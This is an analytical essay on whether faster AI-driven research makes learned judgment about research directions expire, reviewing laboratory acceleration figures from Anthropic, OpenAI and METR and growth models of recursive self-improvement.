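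A model can learn to discount old evidence without examples from several regimes, because an algorithm like Mazzetto and Upfal's can estimate how much past data to use from the data itself. This works for experiments, but research programmes produce too few outcomes for the method to work.

If automation shortens regimes from years to months, a model could observe 11 changes within a few years and learn sooner how to respond to them. Those lessons would help with the next change only if it had similar causes. Chung suggests that energy could become the next bottleneck, and a model that had observed only the effects of ever cheaper computing might be poorly prepared for that.

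## What AI laboratories report about automated research

Several AI companies now publish figures on how much of their research is done by AI systems. The figures suggest that one company's models are improving about twice as fast as before, and that researchers produce far more code and run more experiments. But none of the companies reports how many research directions it reached a reliable verdict on, or how long the verdicts took.

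### How much faster AI is improving

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index. It estimates that the best models' score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Two years later, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made AI researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much.

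Automated research can explain little of the change in 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the amount of code each of the company's engineers added per day stayed constant from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb only in 2025, when its Claude models could run code themselves. A field's pace can therefore nearly double while people still do almost all the research.

Newer estimates cover only Anthropic. In its August risk report, the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In September, Anthropic reported no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document released with the model.

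METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and published its own estimate on 5 November. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes the main findings. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, although METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

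METR compared Anthropic's current pace with its past pace, while the system card counted only the acceleration due to AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's rough guess that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast, just short of twofold. The two assessments still differ somewhat. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also reviewed the August risk report and concluded that it understated the acceleration.

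The estimate of 1.9 depends partly on models that Anthropic hasn't released. The company had calculated 1.7 without the newest of them. thezvi concedes that the released models alone could fit a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived, with no lasting change in the rate of progress. A single jump might make many research heuristics expire once, while a lasting acceleration could shorten their half-life for years. The evidence for a lasting change is very recent, since three of the unreleased models finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

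METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It is less sure that the acceleration extends beyond tasks that a computer or a language model can grade, and messier tasks may not have sped up as much. Chan and Huamani report the same caveat in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted this drawback in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would help other developers speed up too.

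Suppose heuristics expire twice as fast when models improve twice as fast. With an original half-life of five years and a two-year wait for verdicts, a lesson would arrive with 57% of its advantage over guessing instead of 76%. It would keep 70% at METR's low figure of a 1.3-fold speed-up and 44% at its high figure of a threefold speed-up. These losses are much smaller than those under a tenfold speed-up. They could be smaller still, because a laboratory can raise its models' scores by applying the same recipe more efficiently, in which case few verdicts on research options need to change.

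### What the laboratories count

Anthropic's best-known figure is that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added in May 2026. Anthropic believes the eightfold increase overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's total effective output, assuming that new lines of code are as good and as concise as old ones. He notes that others at METR disagree.

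Much faster coding may do little to speed up verdicts. If coding takes half of the time to a verdict and becomes eight times faster, the whole process becomes only about 1.8 times faster. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and Anthropic reports running into it. The company says people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, and staff now have far more new ideas than it can pursue. More untried ideas give a research judge more options to rank but don't add outcome labels.

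Staff surveys give higher figures. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic research staff was that they produced four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. By October, staff using the best internal model put the figure at about 12 times. METR treats the October polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In an earlier review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised the sample size and framing of a staff survey.

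People may also use AI for extra tasks that weren't worth doing before, so METR (2026) asked separately about speed and the value of the work in its survey of AI users. Similarly, if researchers run many experiments they would once have skipped as unimportant, the number of labels grows faster than their knowledge of the choices that matter.

In September 2026, Anthropic introduced an R&D Automation Index based on Slack messages and other work records. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the index's scale, developed by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, but had not reached AL5 in any area measured. Business Today's *Anthropic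 says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the company acknowledges the lack of standard methods and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. The index measures who does the work, not whether it succeeds, so a research direction that Claude pursued for a month and then abandoned could raise it.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announces that the company has built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour, compared with less than one before June. Experiments per active experimenter were at their highest since tracking began in January 2025, though OpenAI's computing power had also grown.

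| Measure | Source | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of Anthropic's capability index | METR, using Anthropic's data | 1.9 times the rate before October 2025 |
| Code added per engineer per day | Anthropic | 8 times the 2024 level |
| Research and development led by Claude | Anthropic | under 1% to 26% in six months |
| Agent workdays per human workday | OpenAI | under 1 to 3.1 in about three months |
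| Verdicts on whole research directions | No published figure | Unknown |

OpenAI uses an AI classifier to look for the actual outcome of each agent task. Success rates generally rose between January and July for both short and long tasks, but they exclude tasks with uncertain outcomes, which probably include many of those that take longest to judge. In over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to intervene at least once. People still decide which ideas and results to pursue, and agents spend a minimal share of their output on high-level planning.

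A laboratory can also run about as many experiments as before while learning less about its newest model. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. The following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59%, but researchers offset about 85% of the decline by shifting work to other models, so total experimentation hardly changed. If some methods work differently on Astra, results from the other models would be a poor substitute for the missing Astra results.

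### Choosing the next research step

Anthropic has also tested Claude's judgment during research. It searched real working sessions from January to March 2026 for moments when a researcher took a detour, such as following a wrong lead about why a training run kept crashing. Claude models read only what happened before the detour and proposed a next step. Another Claude, with access to how the session turned out, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better.

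Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. The comparisons covered 129 moments, so the sampling error is about eight points either way. Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher could have made a better choice. On 127 other moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20%. If those rates held, Mythos Preview would match researchers overall only if they could have chosen better in about two thirds of all moments.

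The judge had information showing that the researcher's step had led to a detour, but it could only guess where the models' suggestions would have led, because nobody carried them out. The judge was also a Claude model, so it might have shared the outdated assumptions of the models it was judging.

Still, the method could produce many fresh labels for tactical choices. A detour is clear by the end of a session, and Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time in August. If engineers tested the suggestions that looked better, they could replace the judge's guess with a measured result. A laboratory could then retrain a judge of next steps on recent outcomes, no matter how quickly the field moved. These labels wouldn't show whether the project was worth starting.

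### Research with and without a measurable target

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude agents had completed an open-ended AI safety project on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's own score and the score the strong model achieved after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of this gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined working time, using about $18,000 of computing.

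The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and decided how to score it. The agents quickly learned which methods raised the score in their test. It was more important to know whether those methods help at full scale, which required another test. The results there were less favourable, and the methods didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic deploys.

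In work from August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues also gave automated researchers problems with measurable targets. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) examined open questions instead. Its agents did the engineering in two case studies, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases can't establish how often agents fail, since even if researchers would accept 78% of such results, they would reject two in a row about 5% of the time. But the contrast between the two papers fits other findings. In TasteVal, models chose experiments best when they could see a score, and in a study by Baig and colleagues, the best model judged research proposals less well than experienced researchers did.

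Anthropic argues that weak judgment about research directions may not hold back progress much. In its view, ideas as important as the transformer come years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, most research choices get quick feedback, and the few that don't matter less than the expiry argument assumes. But Anthropic also says that recognising dead ends, which requires judging a whole direction, is one of the skills in which people still have an advantage. A laboratory that is good at fixing whatever breaks could spend months improving a dead-end method before anyone stopped the work.

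### Activity, verdicts and the missing ratio

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, so each release involved up to 2.2 times as much coding activity as before. If research followed the same pattern, with drift doubling and verdicts on directions rising by 30%, drift per label would rise by 54%. By the drift-to-feedback formula, a judge's learning error would then grow by 15% to 24%, which would leave her judgment far from useless. Software releases are only an analogy for verdicts on research directions, though, and those verdicts could have increased by more than 30% or not at all.

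Researchers now get many more experiment scores, and feedback may well have kept pace with the field for choices that those scores can settle. The public evidence on whether it has kept pace for whole research directions consists of a few projects and some staff impressions. METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in that assessment, and Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

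To measure feedback, a laboratory would have to publish how many research directions it started, how many it later judged to have succeeded or failed, how long each judgment took, and how many directions were still open. It should define success and failure in advance and count all experiments on one idea as a single direction. An average over only the finished directions would underestimate how long judgments take, because it would leave out the slowest ones.

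Measuring drift requires retesting old decisions. Each year, the laboratory could rerun the comparisons for a random sample of choices it had settled a year earlier, including the options it had rejected, under current conditions. If 20 of 200 results changed, the yearly drift rate would probably be between 6% and 15%. Retesting choices about large training runs would cost too much to do often, so the estimate would be least certain for those choices, which matter most.

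Dividing the drift rate by the yearly number of verdicts would give the drift per label. These figures wouldn't reveal which methods worked, so McCandlish's reason for the redactions would apply to them much less. Anthropic plans to update its automation index regularly and could publish the figures with it.

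## Growth models: does expiring judgment limit recursive automation?

Growth models can estimate whether progress would keep accelerating if AI systems improved AI research. None of three prominent recent models includes the expiry of research taste. Adding expiry in a simple way slows the acceleration but doesn't stop it, unless verdicts take longer as AI systems improve.

### Taste in the AI Futures model

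In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, taste multiplies the value of experiments. Let T be taste, X the rate at which a company can run experiments, and S software efficiency, which doubles when a company needs half as much computing to reach the same capability. Apart from a constant, progress follows

growth rate of S = T × X / S^β,

where β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The modellers set the taste of a median researcher at 1 and that of a researcher at the 99.9th percentile at 3.7, so the second makes 3.7 times as much progress with the same experiments.

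The taste of AI systems doubles m times for each doubling of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. The difficulty of progress doubles β times for each doubling of software efficiency. If m is greater than β, better taste alone makes each doubling of capability take less time than the last. With m = 0.6 and β = 0.4, for example, ten doublings of software efficiency make taste 64 times better and progress 16 times harder, so progress becomes four times as fast. Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, chose parameters that give this acceleration a 38% chance.

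Taste in this model depends only on effective compute, so it can't go out of date. An AI trained with ten times as much effective compute has better taste, however much the field has changed since the outcomes it learned from. The modellers also assume that data improve in proportion to algorithms. Lifland suspects that modelling data properly would lengthen the forecast a little. Fresh outcome labels are one kind of data that could improve more slowly than algorithms.

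If taste were a depreciating stock, as Sourbut suggests, doubling both the number of experiments and the pace of the field would leave taste at the same level. If the pace doubled but the number of useful experiments didn't change, taste would eventually fall to half that level.

### Models without a separate term for taste

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, by Davidson and Houlden, models what happens once AI systems do all AI research. In a software intelligence explosion, these systems improve their own software faster and faster without needing more chips. The model has three main parameters: how much research speeds up at first, how much progress additional research brings, and how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. Davidson and Houlden put that limit 6 to 16 factors of ten away, or 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent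 rate.

Let S be software efficiency, and let r be the number of times it doubles when total past research effort doubles. If AI systems supply the effort in proportion to their efficiency, the growth rate of S is proportional to S^(1 − 1/r), so progress accelerates when r is above 1. Estimates of r come from past research, so they already include whatever progress researchers lost to outdated taste at the old pace, but not the extra loss from working at a much faster one.

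METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) doesn't separate taste from software engineering either, so it doesn't forecast what happens after AI systems have automated research.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether better AI speeds up research enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or computing. They describe each step with an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. Progress accelerates by itself if

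(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of capability to algorithms) > 1.

They estimate the first factor at about 1 and the third at about 6.5, so the second must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means a model that scores one point higher on Epoch's Capabilities Index would have to make research about 15% more productive.

Nobody has measured that response directly, so Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when it was unclear whether AI benefited engineers at all. Anthropic staff have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity. That works out to about 9% per point, well short of 15%, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high. They also think the response is increasing. Staff later estimated a twelvefold gain, which would imply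 that the threshold has been crossed if the newer model scored less than about seven points above the earlier one. However, such surveys are very weak evidence.

In the paper, Cunningham and colleagues mention taste only as something AI systems may lack, which would leave research dependent on people. They leave modelling taste to future work. In a note published by METR (2026), two of them write that they don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming and can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

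### Whether retraining time blocks an explosion

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025) tests whether a delay that stays fixed while everything else speeds up would stop an explosion. The delay is the roughly three months it takes to train a leading model.

The analysis starts from the number of times software efficiency must double before the pace of progress doubles. In the model above, that number is r/(r − 1), or five if r is 1.25. Forethought's central estimate is also about five, although it could be as low as two or above ten. To double the speed of the whole cycle of research and retraining, a company must also halve training time. It can do this by using one doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model with half the computing, instead of a better model with the same computing. The pace then doubles after six doublings of efficiency instead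 of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. If one doubling would have been enough without retraining, the company now needs two, so retraining slows acceleration most in the fastest scenarios.

Forethought also simulated an explosion that begins when algorithms are already improving about ten times as fast as today. The table shows how many months the simulation takes to reach infinite capability. In reality, capability would reach some other limit first.

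| Doublings of efficiency before the pace doubles | No retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

In the simulation, retraining makes the explosion take two to three and a half times as long, compared with only 20% longer in the first analysis. This is because the simulation begins with long training runs, while the first analysis assumes that companies shorten them gradually as research speeds up. Retraining would therefore delay the explosion more if automation were sudden than if it were gradual. Both results also assume that companies can spread a training run over more chips. If they can't do that well enough, the delay could be much longer.

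Part of this reasoning also applies to outcome latency. The efficiency gain that halves the length of a training run would also halve the time needed to test a method at the same scale, but it wouldn't shorten a year-long study of users or chips.

### An illustrative model with expiring taste

Suppose a laboratory with perfectly fresh taste would make progress K times as fast as today. Without any learned taste, it would keep 30% of that pace. The other 70% depends on lessons that lose value while the laboratory waits for verdicts. If 0.3 years of that wait can't be shortened, and heuristics have a half-life of five years at today's pace, the actual pace k is

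k = K(0.3 + 0.7 × 2^(−0.06k)).

The 0.06 is the fixed delay divided by the half-life. All of these numbers are assumptions chosen for illustration.

The pace appears on both sides of the equation because faster progress makes judgment go out of date sooner, and outdated judgment slows progress. When K = 10, a laboratory working at pace 10 would find that its lessons kept 66% of their advantage, which supports a pace of only 7.6. At 7.6, the lessons are fresher and support a pace of 8.1. The pace settles near 8 because any slowdown gives judgment time to catch up.

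The table shows where the pace settles under other assumptions.

| Assumptions | K = 10 | K = 100 | K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of pace kept without taste, fixed delay of 0.3 years | 8.0 | 42 | 300 |
| No progress without taste | 7.4 | 29 | 66 |
| 60% of pace kept without taste | 8.8 | 63 | 600 |
| Fixed delay of 11 days | 9.7 | 80 | 421 |
| Fixed delay of one year | 6.0 | 31 | 300 |

At K = 2, close to METR's estimate of Anthropic's recent speed-up, the first row would give a pace of 1.9, so expiry would be barely noticeable. At K = 100, expiry cuts the pace by more than half. But it can never cut the pace by more than 70%, because the laboratory keeps 30% of its pace even when its lessons are worthless.

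The length of the fixed delay matters most at intermediate speeds. At very high speeds, almost all learned taste has expired, and the result depends on how much the laboratory can do without it. If the laboratory can do nothing without taste, increasing K from 100 to 1,000 raises the pace only from 29 to 66.

In every row, though, a higher K still brings a higher k, so this kind of expiry can't turn an accelerating process into a slowing one. Cunningham and colleagues' threshold would stay at 15%, because taste doesn't become staler when the pace is constant. Expiry would only weaken the acceleration above the threshold.

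We can combine the first row with Forethought's estimate of five doublings. If software efficiency triples each year at today's pace, raising K from 10 to 100 would take 4.9 months if taste stays fresh and 7.4 months if it expires, about 50% longer. Even this probably overstates the effect, because the formula assumes a steady pace. In a rapid acceleration, the field was moving more slowly when the newest lessons were learned, so they would be less outdated than the formula implies.

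### Slow verdicts and costly mistakes

Expiry could slow progress much more if the constants in the example got worse as AI improved. Verdicts might take longer if each new method needed testing in a larger training run or on a new kind of chip. Taste would then become staler even if the field moved at a constant pace, and progress could stop accelerating even though the formula with a fixed delay predicts continued acceleration.

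The share of its pace that a laboratory keeps without taste might also shrink. Suppose one in 20 research directions succeeds, but one in five succeeds when a laboratory chooses with fresh taste. With the same number of attempts, a laboratory that chooses blindly gets a quarter as many successes on average. If each laboratory can run only five full-scale attempts a year, the one choosing blindly has a 77% chance of finding nothing that year, compared with 33% for the one with fresh taste. More small experiments won't help if their results don't predict which attempt will work at full scale.

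Another possibility is that research speeds up only where results can be judged quickly. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with problems such as running models efficiently, where checking an answer takes few resources, than with designing new architectures. They show how this can produce a temporary "growth spurt". If two necessary processes each use half of the computing and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, total computing falls to 55% of what it was, a 1.8-fold gain. However much that process improves, the gain can't exceed twofold until the other process improves too. If judgment about the other process keeps expiring, the spurt could end at that limit.

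Another problem is that nobody has outcome labels from a regime that has only just begun. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* argues more generally that once AI systems surpass people, they can't get better data from human experts and have to produce it themselves. Forethought expects this to slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it, partly because reinforcement learning can already produce data of superhuman quality. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, so it helps less with choosing a whole research programme.

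The clearest sign that these limits were binding would be that a larger share of full-scale attempts failed while scores on small experiments kept improving. The failures would have to be concentrated in choices based on older verdicts, since laboratories might also fail more often by taking more ambitious risks. This view would gain further support if verdicts on whole research directions took as long as before, or longer, while the rest of research sped up.

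### Replacing taste with parallel trials

A laboratory that can't tell which experiment will work can run many at once. In the example where one in 20 directions succeeds, 45 independent attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success, whereas 11 would be enough with fresh taste. If each attempt takes a day and costs $100, the 34 extra attempts add $3,400 but no time, because they run in parallel. If each attempt is a three-month training run costing $10 million, the extra attempts add $340 million.

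In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, computing is a weaker substitute for research taste because additional computing brings diminishing returns. When computing is the bottleneck, the number of useful experiments grows with computing to the power of 0.65. A company that replaced a researcher whose taste is 3.7 with one whose taste is 1 would therefore need about 7.5 times as much computing to make the same progress. That might be feasible for small experiments, but computing is projected to be scarce once AI systems write all the code.

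Sourbut's essay *You can't skip exploration* gives another reason to think that trials can substitute for much of researchers' taste. He separates the number of experiments from how well researchers choose them and how much they learn from each. He speculates that the steady gains described by Wright's law occur where organisations already choose and learn about as well as they can, so progress depends mainly on running more experiments. In such a field, outdated taste would matter less than a shortage of experiments.

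Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, doubts that research can be split into parallel tasks without limit. Some experiments can start only after others have finished, and some steps within a training run must happen in order. More chips allow more runs at once but can shorten each run only so far. Researchers must also combine what they learn and avoid repeating one another's work. AI systems can share code and experiment records more easily than people, so full automation might bring a large one-time gain in coordination.

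Trammell distinguishes three outcomes. If the technology for dividing up research improves at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, the usual forecasts still hold. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than the technological frontier advances, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

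Parallel trials also work poorly if every AI researcher has the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. If 45 copies of a model propose only ten different directions, and copies with the same direction succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one direction works falls from 90% to 40%.

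Trammell proposes giving ever larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model efficiently, and measuring progress over a fixed period to see when extra agents start duplicating work. Adding a second group with the same computing budget, which chose at random from workable proposals instead of using a trained judge, would measure how much a laboratory slows down without taste. If the random group progressed almost as fast, expiry would matter little. If it fell far behind even with many more agents, parallel trials would be a poor replacement for taste.

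### Shorter delays and faster learning

Good simulations could reduce the fixed delay. In the example, cutting the delay from 0.3 years to 11 days raises the pace at K = 100 from 42 to 80. But engineers build a simulation from what they already know, so it may fail on a method that works in a new way. The best evidence that simulations can help would be if they ranked new methods in the same order as later full-scale tests, including methods invented after the simulations were built.

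AI companies could also choose research that gives quick answers. Lifland expects that once they have abundant AI labour, they will favour directions that need more labour and less computing for experiments, though he doesn't include this in his model. Many such directions would also give faster results. Companies would still need slow experiments if the largest gains came from larger training runs or new hardware.

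More capable models might need fewer outcomes to work out what has changed. With the 20-part checklist from learning theory, a judge needed about 320 new labels to recover after most verdicts flipped. A model that understood why the old methods had stopped working might need only 20 labels. This would make relearning much easier in fields where few research programmes finish each year.

Current models don't yet show this ability consistently. Ou and Burnham's July 2026 report, listed on Epoch AI's *The future of AI* page, found that leading models didn't improve over 30 playthroughs of the board game Earthborne Rangers and scored far below expert human players. This result may not carry over to research, and newer models may learn faster. A stronger test would put a research judge in a field that had just changed abruptly and count how many fresh outcomes it needed to regain its accuracy.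 Even a model that needed only one outcome would have to wait for it.
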